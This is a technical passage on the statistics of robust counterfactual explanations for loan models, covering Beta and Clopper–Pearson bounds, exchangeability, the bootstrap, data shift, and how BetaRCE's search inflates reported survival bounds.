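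Now suppose that all 1,000 have a survival probability of 0.89. About 123 will pass, and the bank's software will report 95% confidence for each, even though all of them fall short of the required survival probability.

The procedure for calculating a frequentist 95% lower confidence bound guarantees that, whatever the true p, the bound exceeds it in at most 5% of repeated tests. Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound exact because it meets this guarantee. With 29 models, advice with p just under 0.9 passes 4.7% of the time. If all 1,000 pieces of advice had p = 0.89, about 34 would pass.

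All 34 would still be inadequate advice. The frequentist guarantee limits how often inadequate advice is accepted, but it doesn't limit the share of accepted advice that is inadequate. That share depends on the mix of advice the bank tests, which is why the Bayesian calculation needs a prior.

The Jeffreys prior is popular partly because its intervals usually also come close to the frequentist standard. But Brown and colleagues note that the Jeffreys lower limit is too large when every trial succeeds, and they offer a modified version that uses the Clopper–Pearson value in that case. BetaRCE uses the unmodified limit, and at its usual settings a result passes only when every trial succeeds.

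One-sided bounds need separate testing, because a two-sided interval can miss too often on one side and too rarely on the other and still have about the right total error rate. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, tested ten methods as one-sided 95% bounds with 30 trials. They calculated each method's coverage, the probability that the bound is on the correct side of the true p, for values of p from 0.001 to 0.999. The Jeffreys bound's coverage dropped sharply near both ends of this range. With 30 successes out of 30, the Jeffreys lower bound is 0.938, so if p is just below that value, the bound is too high 15% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson coverage never fell below 95%, and it was 100% for every p above 0.905, because the lower bound cannot exceed 0.905 with 30 trials.

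The drop in the Jeffreys coverage remains however many models are trained, because advice with p just below δ_max produces a unanimous result about 15% of the time whatever the ensemble size. Adding models only moves the drop closer to p = 1. With 32 models, accepting advice at a level of 0.9 meets the frequentist standard, since advice with p below 0.9 passes at most 3.4% of the time. The reported bound of 0.942 does not meet it. A bank could fairly tell an applicant that the advice had passed a 95% test for a level of 0.9, but it should be more careful about quoting 0.942.

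Tony Cai, one of Brown's co-authors, published a bound in 2005 that corrects for the skew of the binomial distribution. According to Thulin, Cai recommended it for general use and found that one-sided versions of the textbook and Wilson intervals perform very poorly. Liu and Kott found that the coverage of Cai's bound is good almost everywhere but falls to 88% for some values of p near 1. The bound offers little protection when the ensemble is unanimous, which is the case that matters here, because it requires 20 models to certify a level of 0.9, only two more than the Jeffreys prior requires.

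A bank has reason to use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, because robust counterfactuals are meant to have a p near 1, and approximate methods tend to have their worst coverage near 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the guarantee for every p. Thulin reports the usual argument for approximate methods, which is that coverage should be right on average over all values of p and that few people are interested in the extremes. Thulin also observes that exact methods make the most sense when the data are sure to be binomial, as independent approvals and rejections are.

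Thulin found that the exact one-sided bound is farther from the true value than the Jeffreys bound by about 1/(2n) on average, or 1.6 percentage points with 32 models. This seems a small drawback if the bank wants to promise a minimum survival probability. Certifying a level of 0.9 takes 11 more models than with the Jeffreys prior, and the code barely changes. The exact bound is `beta.ppf(1 - alpha, z, k - z + 1)`, or 0 if no model approves.

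A cautious bound isn't cautious for every purpose, though. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the Rule of Three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean, based on a prior they had worked out with medical experts, gave 5.3%. The upper limit exaggerated the test's error rate, which made a real illness look less likely.

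A bank could make the same mistake after a retraining. Suppose the new model rejects an applicant whose advice passed with 32 approvals out of 32, and the bank wonders whether the model is faulty. If the bank uses the lower bound of 0.942 as the probability that her advice survives, it will calculate a 5.8% chance of rejection without a fault. The posterior mean of 0.985 gives a chance of 1.5%, which makes the rejection much stronger evidence of a fault.

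### Changing k and α

In a test on the HELOC consumer credit data with 32 models, Stępka and colleagues varied α and measured how often the resulting counterfactuals survived new models. A higher α raised the average survival rate only slightly and widened the gap between that rate and the lower bound.

This is at least partly because the ensemble is small. At a required level of 0.9, all 32 models must agree for any α from 0.92 to 0.99, so raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the reported bound without changing which advice passes. The bank can accept one rejection among the 32 models at α = 0.9, while no advice can pass at α = 0.999, even if all 32 agree.

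They also varied k. Larger ensembles gave narrower intervals for p, but the average survival rate did not depend strongly on k. They recommend the smallest k that can reach the required level, which limits the amount of retraining. But with the Jeffreys prior and this k, advice with p just below the required level passes the test 15% of the time. The average survival rate can hide this because advice with p well above the required level offsets advice below it. The average also leaves out good advice that the test rejected.

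A bank that can easily train many models could choose k by setting limits on how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose it wants advice with p = 0.9 to pass at most 5% of the time and advice with p = 0.97 to pass at least 90% of the time. The smallest ensemble that meets both limits has 103 models, of which up to five may reject the applicant. If that is too many to train, the bank can lower the required level: 14 models that all accept the applicant are enough to certify 0.8 with the exact bound.

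## What must be true for the bound to hold?

Training more models narrows the posterior for the survival probability p, but it does not correct for false assumptions. The derivation relies on four assumptions, each at a different step.

1. The bank settles on the explanation before it sees how the ensemble treats it. The likelihood pᶻ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶻ is the probability of the results for a point that those results did not help to choose.
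2. The k retrained models are independent draws from the admissible models. Only then can the bank multiply the probabilities of the separate results.
3. The model that the bank deploys later comes from the same distribution. The posterior for p does not need this, but the prediction that the next model approves with probability (a + z)/(a + b + k) does.
4. Every model either keeps the promised label or does not. The update adds 1 to a or to b, and it has no rule for anything in between.

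The explanation must be chosen before the ensemble is run. A bank meets this requirement if it picks £57,000 using only its current model and then runs the ensemble once. BetaRCE's own search does not meet it, because it moves the point until enough of the 32 models approve, which favours points that those particular models happen to approve more often than other models would.

### Independent and exchangeable models

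The 32 results are independent only if p is known. The bank does not know p, so each approval raises the probability it assigns to the next. With the Jeffreys prior, it gives the first model a 50% chance of approving the applicant. If that model approves, the chance for the next one rises to 75%, and after 32 approvals in a row it is 98.5%. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows that this dependence gives any two results a covariance equal to the variance of the unknown p.

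The Beta calculation therefore needs something weaker than independence, which statisticians call exchangeability. Results are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their probability, so that "approve, approve, reject" is as likely as "reject, approve, approve". Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no results is a mixture of independent draws. In the form that *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives, the probability of a sequence with z survivals is

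P(X₁, …, Xₖ) = ∫ pᶻ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶻ dG(p),

where G is a distribution over p, and p is the share of survivals in the long run. The Jeffreys prior is one choice of G. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that some G exists, but not that it is a Beta distribution.

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) emphasises that, for de Finetti, exchangeability describes a person's information, not the mechanism behind the data. If the bank finds out that one of its 32 training runs used a damaged file, it can no longer treat the results as exchangeable, even though the models have not changed.

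A badly designed ensemble also breaks the assumption. Suppose the bank draws only eight bootstrap files and trains four models on each, with different seeds. Two models from the same file are more likely to agree than two from different files, so the results are not exchangeable. If the seed made no difference, 32 approvals would amount to eight separate results, and the lower bound would be 0.79 instead of 0.94. The bank can avoid this by drawing a new file for every model.

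De Finetti's theorem also requires a sequence that could go on forever. Some finite exchangeable sequences are not mixtures of independent draws, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) points out. For example, if a bank has only two candidate models, one that approves the applicant and one that rejects her, and tests them in random order, both orders are equally likely, but the first result determines the second.

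A short list of admissible models has the same effect on a larger scale. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained models with 25 specified combinations of settings, keeping the data and seed fixed. If a bank considered those 25 models the only admissible ones, and all equally likely, it could test each one and know p exactly, but the Beta calculation would still give an uncertain estimate.

### Survival as a yes or no

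When a loan model can only approve or reject, each result is a clear yes or no. If it can also refer a case to a human underwriter, the bank has to decide beforehand whether a referral counts as survival. Suppose 30 models approve the applicant, two refer her and none rejects her. If a referral counts as survival, the lower bound is 0.942. If it counts as failure, the bound is 0.838, and the advice doesn't meet a required level of 0.9.

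A training run that crashes produces no result either. The bank can safely leave that run out if the crash had nothing to do with how the finished model would have treated the applicant.

Using the models' scores as fractional counts would not solve the problem, because an average score is not a survival probability.

### A next model from the same distribution

Even a correct posterior for p can mislead the applicant if the bank's next model is not drawn from the distribution of admissible models. Stępka and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not hold for changes outside that distribution.

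Every bootstrap sample comes from the bank's one file of past applications, so it can only repeat or omit records in that file. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants on file are self-employed. Their share varies between bootstrap samples with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so nearly every sample has between 9% and 11%. If the share rises to 20% next year, no ensemble of a practical size will include a model trained on a sample with that share.

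Trends cause the same difficulty. Suppose wages rise by 5% before the applicant reapplies, and the income the model requires rises with them, from £54,900 to £57,645. Her £57,000 then survives with a probability of 26% instead of 98%, while the ensemble trained on the old file still gives a posterior mean of 0.985.

Advice on how to reverse a decision is often called "recourse". De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, showed theoretically that trends can invalidate even recourse designed to be robust. They recommend modelling how the population changes from historical data and accounting for those changes when searching for recourse.

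Some changes have nothing to do with the data. If the bank raises its approval threshold from a score of 0.5 to 0.6, its old counts of approvals are out of date, but it can correct them without retraining if it kept the scores. A new feature is harder to deal with. If the next model also uses how long an applicant has lived at her address, the old advice contains no value for that feature, and M′(x) is undefined until someone supplies one.

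A bank can include population shifts among the admissible models if it specifies how large they may be. The workshop paper *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* does this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The method simulates shifts within a chosen distance of the original data and estimates the survival probability from them, so the estimate is reliable only if that distance is well chosen.

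The advice itself can also change the population. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers tend to be active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there. Many of them use tools that post code automatically, so activity no longer indicates skill. The next model ignores activity and rejects the people who followed the advice.

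When König and colleagues refitted the model in a simulation based on college data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations fell by nearly 80%. They had deliberately made it easier to change a symptom of merit than a cause, so the figure does not represent typical advice. In all their experiments, acceptance rates stayed the same when the advice was to change a cause, such as by earning a degree. The bank cannot detect such a drop by resampling data it collected before it gave anyone advice.

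### Banks choose their models

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object to treating the next model as a random draw, because developers often train several models of similar accuracy and choose one. They propose that the bank use this choice to keep its advice valid. If the bank trains n models and deploys one that approves the applicant, if any of them does, the probability that its advice survives rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten models, the probability for the original advice of £55,000 would rise from 54% to more than 99.9%.

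Selection can also lower her chance of approval. If the bank deployed whichever of ten models had the highest income requirement, even £57,000 would be enough only if all ten models approved it. The probability of that is 0.982¹⁰, or about 83%.

A bank would probably also discard an inaccurate retrained model. Ganesh and colleagues trained 100 bootstrap models and kept those whose loss, a measure of prediction error, was within a set limit. If an ensemble is meant to represent future deployed models, its members should pass the same checks as those models.

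Biologists have a similar problem when they use the bootstrap to test evolutionary trees. They count how many trees built from resampled data contain a particular group of species. Makarenkov, Boc and colleagues (2010), in *Weighted bootstrapping*, object that the traditional count weights all trees equally, however well each fits its data.

### Resampling an old file and collecting a new one

Resampling the old dataset differs from collecting a new one, even if the population stays the same. The bootstrap treats the data as if they were the whole population (Horowitz, 2018, *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*). It is called consistent if the variation between resamples approaches the variation between real samples as the dataset grows.

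For averages, the bootstrap is consistent exactly when the average, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. Many standard estimates, including those of logistic regression under the usual conditions, behave like averages in large samples. But according to Horowitz, the bootstrap fails for the maximum score estimator, which chooses the linear boundary that classifies the most training cases correctly. Neural networks do not meet the usual conditions, partly because different parameters can produce the same function, so the theory gives no general assurance that the bootstrap works for them.

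An extreme example shows how the bootstrap can overestimate p. Suppose a model copies the outcome of the most similar past applicant, and that among people like x, half repay and half default with no pattern. The current model approves x because the most similar person in its training data happened to repay. In a new dataset, someone else would be the most similar, so the survival probability is 50%. But a bootstrap sample includes the original person 63% of the time. Otherwise the model copies the next most similar person, who repaid with a probability of 50%. On average, the bootstrap would therefore estimate the survival probability at 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 82%.

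Repeated records can also cause problems. *Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (2020) includes an example in which the bootstrap is inconsistent mainly because resamples, unlike the original data, are likely to contain repeats. With neural networks, setting aside validation data after resampling can put copies of the same record in both the training and validation sets. The validation data then no longer test the network on unseen cases, and training may continue for too long. Kostrzewa and Zięba avoided this by resampling only the training data and keeping a separate validation set.

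In other cases the bootstrap exaggerates how much models vary. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) tested resampling whole records in simulated linear regressions. The confidence intervals became too wide as the number of features grew relative to the number of records. Least squares was the method least affected, but with one feature for every ten records, some of its intervals were still 15% wider than they should have been.

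The breast cancer data in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark have about the same ratio, with 30 features and 284 training records. It is unclear how far a result about linear regression applies to their neural networks. If it applies, the ensemble will tend to underestimate p for points well inside the approved region.

Horowitz also describes subsampling, which draws smaller datasets without replacement. Each is a random sample from the population, so the method is consistent under much weaker conditions than the bootstrap. But the models train on fewer records than the deployed model will, so they would usually vary more. Although statisticians can often rescale an estimate to allow for the smaller sample, there is no obvious way to rescale an approval or a rejection.

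### The effect of the random seed

When the bootstrap works as intended, the resampled models scatter around the current model M. Models trained on fresh files scatter around the average model the population would produce. M came from one random file, so the difference between M and a model from a fresh file includes two sampling errors instead of one.

In the applicant's case, the required income has a standard deviation of £1,000 across resamples. If the bank replaced its file with a completely new one of the same size, the change in required income would have a standard deviation of √2 × £1,000, or about £1,414. If the bank instead added an equal number of new records to the old file, the standard deviation of the change would be half that, or about £707.

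The seed can add further variation. An ensemble that keeps the original seed, like the one in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, estimates survival only among models that share M's seed. If the bank changes the seed when it retrains, the estimate leaves out this variation. To include it, the bank should give every model in the ensemble its own seed as well as its own bootstrap sample.

The next table assumes that a new seed changes the required income by an independent amount, also with a standard deviation of £1,000.

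| How the bank trains the next model | Standard deviation of the change | Chance that £57,000 survives |
|---|---|---|
| Old file plus as many new records, same seed | £707 | 99.9% |
| Resampled old file, same seed | £1,000 | 98.2% |
| Resampled old file, new seed | £1,414 | 93.1% |
| Completely new file, same seed | £1,414 | 93.1% |
| Completely new file, new seed | £1,732 | 88.7% |

A bootstrap ensemble with a fixed seed estimates the 98.2% in the second row, regardless of what the bank does later. Training more models would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the values in the other rows.

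### One new model for every applicant

The bound concerns one explanation, but every applicant faces the same new model. Suppose 1,000 applicants have advice with p = 0.95. The bank should expect 50 failures. If the failures were independent, their number would have a standard deviation of about seven and would rarely fall outside 36 to 64.

At the other extreme, all 1,000 pieces of advice might fail under the same 5% of models. Then 19 updates out of 20 would cause no failures, and the remaining one would cause 1,000. The average is still 50 failures per update, and p is still 0.95 for everybody.

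A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose each applicant's income requirement follows a normal distribution across updates, and half the variance comes from a shift that affects everyone equally. Explanations would fail for ten or fewer applicants in half of all updates, for about 250 or more in one update in 20, and for at least 500 in one in 100.

Ganesh and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for robust recourse treat each person separately, and they consider a guarantee for a whole population an open problem. In their experiments, they chose the model that kept the most advice valid, but sometimes no available model kept all of it valid. Two models might also keep advice valid for the same number of people but not the same people, so the bank would have to decide whose advice should fail.

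A bank can learn something about shared failures from its existing ensemble by counting how many applicants each model rejects, rather than how many models approve each applicant. It can also apply the Beta calculation to the whole group by defining survival as "no more than 100 of the 1,000 pieces of advice fail". If all 32 models meet that condition, the lower bound on the probability that the next update meets it is 0.942. The same four assumptions apply, so the bank must choose the limit of 100 before it looks at the results.

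### Several updates in a row

Advice that is likely to survive one update is less likely to survive every one of several. If p were known and the updates were independent, the probability of surviving all m would be pᵐ. Since the bank does not know p, it has to average pᵐ over the posterior. For a Beta(A, B) posterior, the average is

E[pᵐ] = A/(A + B) × (A + 1)/(A + B + 1) × … × (A + m − 1)/(A + B + m − 1).

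After 32 approvals out of 32, the posterior is Beta(32.5, 0.5). The probability of surviving one update is 0.985, and the probability of surviving five is about 0.930. Raising 0.985 to the fifth power gives a slightly lower figure, 0.927, because it treats the survivals as independent. They are dependent because p is unknown, so each survival is evidence that p is high and makes the next survival more likely.

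The lower bound falls much further, to about 0.74. The 5% quantile of p⁵ is the fifth power of the 5% quantile of p, which is 0.942. To certify a level of 0.9 for all five updates, the bank would need a lower bound of about 0.979 on p. With the Jeffreys prior, this takes at least 91 models that all approve.

The relevant probability depends on what the bank has promised. If the bank retrains five times before the applicant reapplies, it assesses her using only the fifth model. If that model is a draw from the admissible models, the advice still has a 0.985 chance of surviving. The advice must survive all five updates if the bank reassesses her after each one or has promised that she can reapply at any time.

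Real updates may not be independent, because successive training files often share records. If this makes the new models agree with one another more often, the chance of surviving all five will be higher than 0.930. But if each update moves the model further from M, later models no longer come from the original distribution, and neither figure applies.

### Mixtures of different changes

A bank may not know whether its next update will involve new data, a new seed or a new architecture. It could include all of these among the admissible models, but it would then have to decide how likely each one is. If change type g has weight w_g and survival probability p_g, the overall survival probability is

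p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … , where the weights add up to 1.

Kostrzewa and colleagues include a weight for each model in their formula for the average prediction, and approximate the average by sampling the models uniformly. If the bank samples uniformly from a list of models, the weight of each type of change is its share of the list. A bank that trains 16 models with new data and 16 with new architectures has implicitly assumed that the two changes are equally likely.

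Suppose a piece of advice survives new data with a probability of 0.99 and a new architecture with a probability of 0.5. If both kinds of update have equal weight, p is 0.745. If only one update in 20 changes the architecture, p is about 0.966, which is above a required level of 0.9, but the advice still fails half the time when the architecture changes.

The ensemble may not reveal this. With these weights, a random draw of 32 models has a 19% chance of containing no model with a new architecture. The bank could then get 32 approvals and a lower bound of 0.942 without testing the change most likely to make the advice fail.

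On the breast cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from APΔS survived small changes to the network's parameters, but only 16% survived a new architecture and 11% a new seed. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore recommend reporting survival rates separately for each type of change.

Separate bounds require training more models. With the Jeffreys prior, certifying a level of 0.9 takes at least 18 models for each type, or 144 for eight types. The bank also needs higher confidence in each bound to be 95% confident that all eight hold. But it no longer has to guess the weights, because p for any mixture is at least as high as the lowest p among its types.

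Separate estimates would also let a bank make the kind of promise Ferrario and Loi suggest. In their example, the bank expects to honour its advice in 90% of cases under normal conditions and 70% under certain named circumstances, and guarantees nothing under others. A bank that tested each type of retraining separately could tell the applicant that its advice should survive a routine data update but might not survive a new architecture.

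## Does the bound still hold after searching for an explanation that passes?

BetaRCE tests many candidate explanations on the same k models and returns one that passes. The bound assumes that the bank chooses the explanation before it runs the ensemble, so the reported value can be too high. The effect is small if the search can move along only one line, but if it can change many features at once, the true survival probability may be far below the bound. The bank should then check the result on models not used in the search.

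### How the search works

The search starts from a base counterfactual, x_b, which an ordinary method produces using only the current model M. BetaRCE then looks for

x* = argmin dist(x_b, x′), over all points x′ that M approves and that pass the Beta test.

The distance here is from the base counterfactual x_b, not from the applicant's original details. The bank may have picked the base method because it changes few features or gives realistic advice, and a point close to x_b is more likely to keep those qualities.

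A pass-or-fail test has no gradient to follow, so BetaRCE uses a random search method called Growing Spheres. The method first draws n random candidates from a sphere around x_b and tests them all. If any pass, it halves the radius and draws again, until none pass. It then draws n candidates from a shell just outside that sphere, and moves outwards shell by shell until at least one passes. It returns the passing candidate nearest to x_b in that shell.

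The published pseudocode works only if x_b fails the test. If x_b passes by a clear margin, every small sphere around it contains passing candidates, so the halving never stops. A bank should therefore test x_b first and skip the search if it passes.

The search tests every candidate on the same k models. It also checks every candidate with M, so each step takes n(k + 1) model evaluations, slightly more than the n·k + 1 that Stępka and colleagues count. The search rarely fails to find an explanation that passes. Kostrzewa and Zięba allowed it 100 steps, and only one of their 3,093 requests reached that limit without finding one.

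### Why passing might seem to be enough

Stępka and colleagues remark that any counterfactual the search returns is (δ, α)-robust because it has passed the verification test. This is correct by their definition, which refers to the posterior. The posterior depends on the number of approvals, and that number is the same however the search found the point.

A Bayesian could further defend the remark by pointing out that Bayes' theorem uses only a prior and data, not the reason someone looked at a particular point. If a bank tests unrelated pieces of advice whose survival probabilities follow the Jeffreys prior, the Beta posterior is correct for those that pass, because the prior already accounts for the mix of good and bad advice.

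But the candidates in a search are related, and the bank has seen more than one count, including failing counts at points slightly nearer to x_b. The returned point is therefore probably close to the edge of the region that all 32 models approve, where another model might well reject it. A full Bayesian calculation would take this into account, but BetaRCE's update uses only the count at the returned point.

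A candidate can also pass by luck. One with p = 0.89, just below a required level of 0.9, gets 32 approvals out of 32 only 2.4% of the time. If one step of the search tested 100 such candidates and their results were independent, at least one would pass 91% of the time. The real figure is lower because a model usually gives neighbouring candidates the same label. The difference depends on the shape of the approved regions and the number of features the search can change.

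### Searching along one line

Suppose our applicant can change only her income, and each retrained model approves her if her income reaches that model's threshold. The nearest income that all k models approve is then the largest of their thresholds, T₁ to Tₖ. This income survives a new model if that model's threshold is no higher.

Let G be the cumulative distribution function of the thresholds, so that an income t has survival probability G(t). Each G(Tᵢ) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and p is the largest of them. Therefore

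P(p ≤ u) = P(every G(Tᵢ) ≤ u) = uᵏ.

This is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(k, 1), whatever the distribution of the thresholds. With 32 models, p has a mean of 32/33, or 0.970, and is below 0.9 with probability 0.9³², or 3.4%.

Searching along one line does not raise the error rate, since fixed advice with p just under 0.9 also passes 3.4% of the time. Suppose p is exactly 0.9 at some income level. The search returns a lower income only if all 32 thresholds are below that level, and in that case a fixed test at that level would also have passed.

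In the applicant's case, the search would stop at about £56,970 on average. If the bank had tested only £57,000, without searching, the advice would have failed the test 44% of the time, leaving the bank with nothing to offer her.

The search makes some of BetaRCE's reported figures too optimistic. The posterior mean of 0.985 implies 15 failures per 1,000 pieces of advice, but the correct average is 30. The reported bound of 0.942 is higher than p about 15% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 32 unanimous models needs no correction for this kind of search, because its value of 0.911 is exactly the 5% quantile of Beta(32, 1).

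The same reasoning works when the test tolerates some rejections. At a required level of 0.8, advice can pass with two rejections out of 32, so the search stops at the third-largest threshold. The survival probability of the advice found there follows Beta(30, 3), so it has a 3.2% chance of being below 0.8.

### Searching over several features

Now suppose the bank's models set a minimum for each of eight features, such as income, savings and years in a job, and that retraining moves each minimum independently. The nearest point that all 32 models approve has every feature at the largest of its 32 minimums. For any one feature, a new model's minimum is at or below that value with an average probability of 0.970. The new model therefore approves the point with an average probability of 0.970⁸, or about 0.78.

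BetaRCE would still report a posterior mean of 0.985 and a lower bound of 0.942, because all 32 models approve the point. But p would be below 0.9 in 98% of searches. Each feature has a reasonable safety margin, but a new model can reject the applicant on any of the eight.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved an optimisation theorem for problems of this type. It gives the worst-case probability that the best point satisfying N randomly drawn constraints will violate a new constraint from the same distribution. In a search for a counterfactual, each retrained model is a constraint, the best point is the one nearest to x_b, and a violation is a rejection.

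Their theorem requires each constraint to allow a convex region. A model's approved region is convex if the model approves every point on the straight line between any two applications it approves. The program must also find the exact optimum.

The proof depends on support constraints. A model is a support constraint if removing it would change the nearest point. With d features, there are at most d support constraints. In two dimensions, for example, two lines determine a corner, and any further line either passes through the same corner or makes no difference. The problem is called fully supported if there are always exactly d of them.

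Take a fully supported problem with m models. Any d of them are equally likely to be the support, so there are C(m, d) equally likely cases, where C(m, d) is the number of ways to choose d models from m. In each case, the other m − d models must all approve the point that the d support models determine. Write q for the survival probability of a point determined by d models alone. The probabilities of all the cases add up to 1, so

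C(m, d) × E[q^(m−d)] = 1 for every m ≥ d.

These equations fix every moment of q, and the only distribution that satisfies them is Beta(1, d). The rest of the calculation resembles BetaRCE's own update. The d support models have determined the point, so only the other k − d models test it, and each of their approvals adds 1 to the first parameter. The survival probability of the returned point therefore follows

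Beta(k − d + 1, d).

With d = 1, this gives Beta(k, 1), as for the single line. With eight features and 32 models, it gives Beta(25, 8), which has a mean of 0.76. In effect, BETARCE starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5) and adds 32 approvals. The correct calculation starts from Beta(1, 8), which has a mean of 0.11, and adds 24 approvals.

Campi and Garatti proved that the chance that p falls below a given level is no higher in any other convex problem than in a fully supported one. The next table shows the fully supported case, which is the worst.

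| Features the search can change | Mean of p, 32 models | Chance that p < 0.9, 32 models | Unanimous models needed for 0.9 at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 3% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 16% | 46 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 37% | 61 |
| 4 | 0.879 | 60% | 76 |
| 8 | 0.758 | 99% | 129 |

Only features that the search can change count towards d. If the bank fixes six of the eight features and lets the search change income and loan size, the bank needs at most 46 models instead of 129.

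These figures follow from a general theorem rather than a study of BetaRCE, and no published analysis of the method appears to calculate them. The closest published work is *Don't Explain Noise* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2022), which applies the same theory to counterfactuals that every tree in a forest assigns to the desired class, provided that each tree is a convex learner.

The theorem needs adjusting if the required level allows some models to reject the explanation, because the search can then choose which models to disregard. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) gives guarantees for doing this by a procedure that repeatedly removes the support constraints of the current solution and solves the problem again. BetaRCE doesn't follow such a procedure and accepts any point with enough approvals, regardless of which models reject it.

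### Real classifiers and random searches

The worst case is often too pessimistic even for convex problems. Campi and Garatti illustrate this with the smallest disc that contains a set of random points. The disc has three adjustable numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius, but sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine all three. Similarly, fewer models can determine a counterfactual if models with a high minimum for one feature tend to have high minimums for the others. If one model has the highest minimum for all eight features, it alone determines the counterfactual, and the mean of p returns to 0.970.

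BetaRCE also doesn't always find the nearest passing point. If passing points make up 0.1% of a shell, 100 random candidates miss them all 90% of the time, and even at 1% they do so 37% of the time. The search therefore tends to go past the nearest passing point and stop where the jointly approved region is wider, which should raise the survival probability.

The theorem also assumes that the approved region is convex. This is true for a logistic regression but generally not for a neural network, because its boundary folds. Without convexity, the returned point may depend on more than d models, so the limit in the table no longer applies. The search could then find a small region that these 32 models happen to approve but most others would reject.

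Integer-valued features also weaken the guarantee. Forel and colleagues use an extension of the theorem that replaces d, the total number of features, with 2^(d−c) × (c + 1) − 1, where c is the number of continuous features. For eight features, this expression equals 8 if all are continuous and 27 if two are discrete.

One could also estimate the effective number of features from experience. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, replace d with an adjustable number θ and fit it to the violation rates of earlier solutions. In one test, they planned 1,000 paths around randomly placed obstacles. Each path had 100 points in a plane, so d was 200, but the program used only 20 sampled obstacle positions (N = 20). The worst-case formula gives no useful bound there, since d is larger than N and the problem isn't convex, but they could still fit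 a Beta distribution to the violation rates.

In their model, the average failure rate is θ/(k + 1). In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, BetaRCE's counterfactuals survived 99.3% of the time on the diabetes data, which have eight features. With 32 models, this gives a θ of about 0.2, far below the worst case of 8, although the average covers eight kinds of model change, some of them mild. In Stępka and colleagues' own bootstrap tests, survival rates were below the posterior mean of 0.985. On consumer credit, for example, the rate was 88.0% at a required level of 0.9 when Growing Spheres supplied the base counterfactuals, which gives a θ of about 4. Factors other than the search may have contributed to these failures, so θ only roughly measures the search's effect.

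A cruder guarantee requires neither convexity nor a count of the features. Suppose the bank lists m candidates before looking at the ensemble, and the program returns the nearest one that all k models approve. Each candidate with p below 0.9 passes with probability at most 0.9ᵏ, so the chance that at least one such candidate passes is at most m × 0.9ᵏ, even if their results are correlated.

With 100 steps of 100 candidates, m is 10,000, and unanimous approval from 116 models keeps this chance below 5%. That is fewer models than the 129 the convex theorem requires with eight features. The bank would have to fix the list of candidates in advance, so it would need to drop the halving stage, in which BetaRCE uses the ensemble's decisions to choose where to search next. Getting all 116 models to approve would also tend to require a bigger change from the applicant.

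### Checking the result on fresh models

A simpler remedy is to keep the search and test its result once on a fresh ensemble. The bank trains a second set of models in the same way as the first and keeps it out of the search. When the search returns a counterfactual, the bank runs it through the second set and calculates the bound from those results alone. The second set had no influence on which counterfactual was chosen, so the ordinary calculation applies again, whatever the shape of the approved regions and however many candidates the search tried.

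For a required level of 0.9 at 95% confidence, the exact bound needs 29 fresh models that all approve. The search already uses 32, so the bank trains 61 models instead of 32. At ten minutes each, the extra models take four hours and 50 minutes on one machine. The bank can use the same two ensembles for every applicant, as long as it doesn't revise anyone's advice after seeing the second ensemble's results and then retest it on that ensemble.

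The search approvals contain some information, but it would be wrong to pool them with the fresh approvals and report 61 out of 61 as if they all came from a fixed test. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) combines the number of support constraints with the number of failures on fresh samples. In its aircraft control example, the support constraints contributed most when there were few fresh samples, and the fresh results contributed most when there were many. The bounds require a convex problem and an exact optimum, so a bank with a neural network cannot rely on them. On a single line, the two kinds of evidence add up, and p follows Beta(61, 1) after 29 fresh approvals.

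The fresh test will often reject the advice even if the search did no harm. On a single line, each of the 61 models is equally likely to be the strictest. The advice passes if the strictest model is among the 32 in the search ensemble, and the probability of that is 32/61, or 52%.

The bank can improve these odds by adding a safety margin before the test. If the search stops at £56,970, the advice has a 57% chance of getting all 29 approvals. Raising the figure by £500 increases the chance to 86%, but the applicant then has to earn £500 more. The guarantee holds for any margin the bank chooses before looking at the fresh results.

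A larger fresh ensemble that tolerates some rejections, such as five out of 103, would also accept good advice more often.

Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark includes a check of this kind for APΔS, the method that Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. After the search returns a counterfactual, the program tests it on a new sample of perturbed networks. This takes little computation because randomly changing a network's parameters requires no retraining. The second test certified 98.9% of the requested counterfactuals on diabetes, 85.9% on breast cancer, 85.4% on consumer credit and 78.0% on wine quality.

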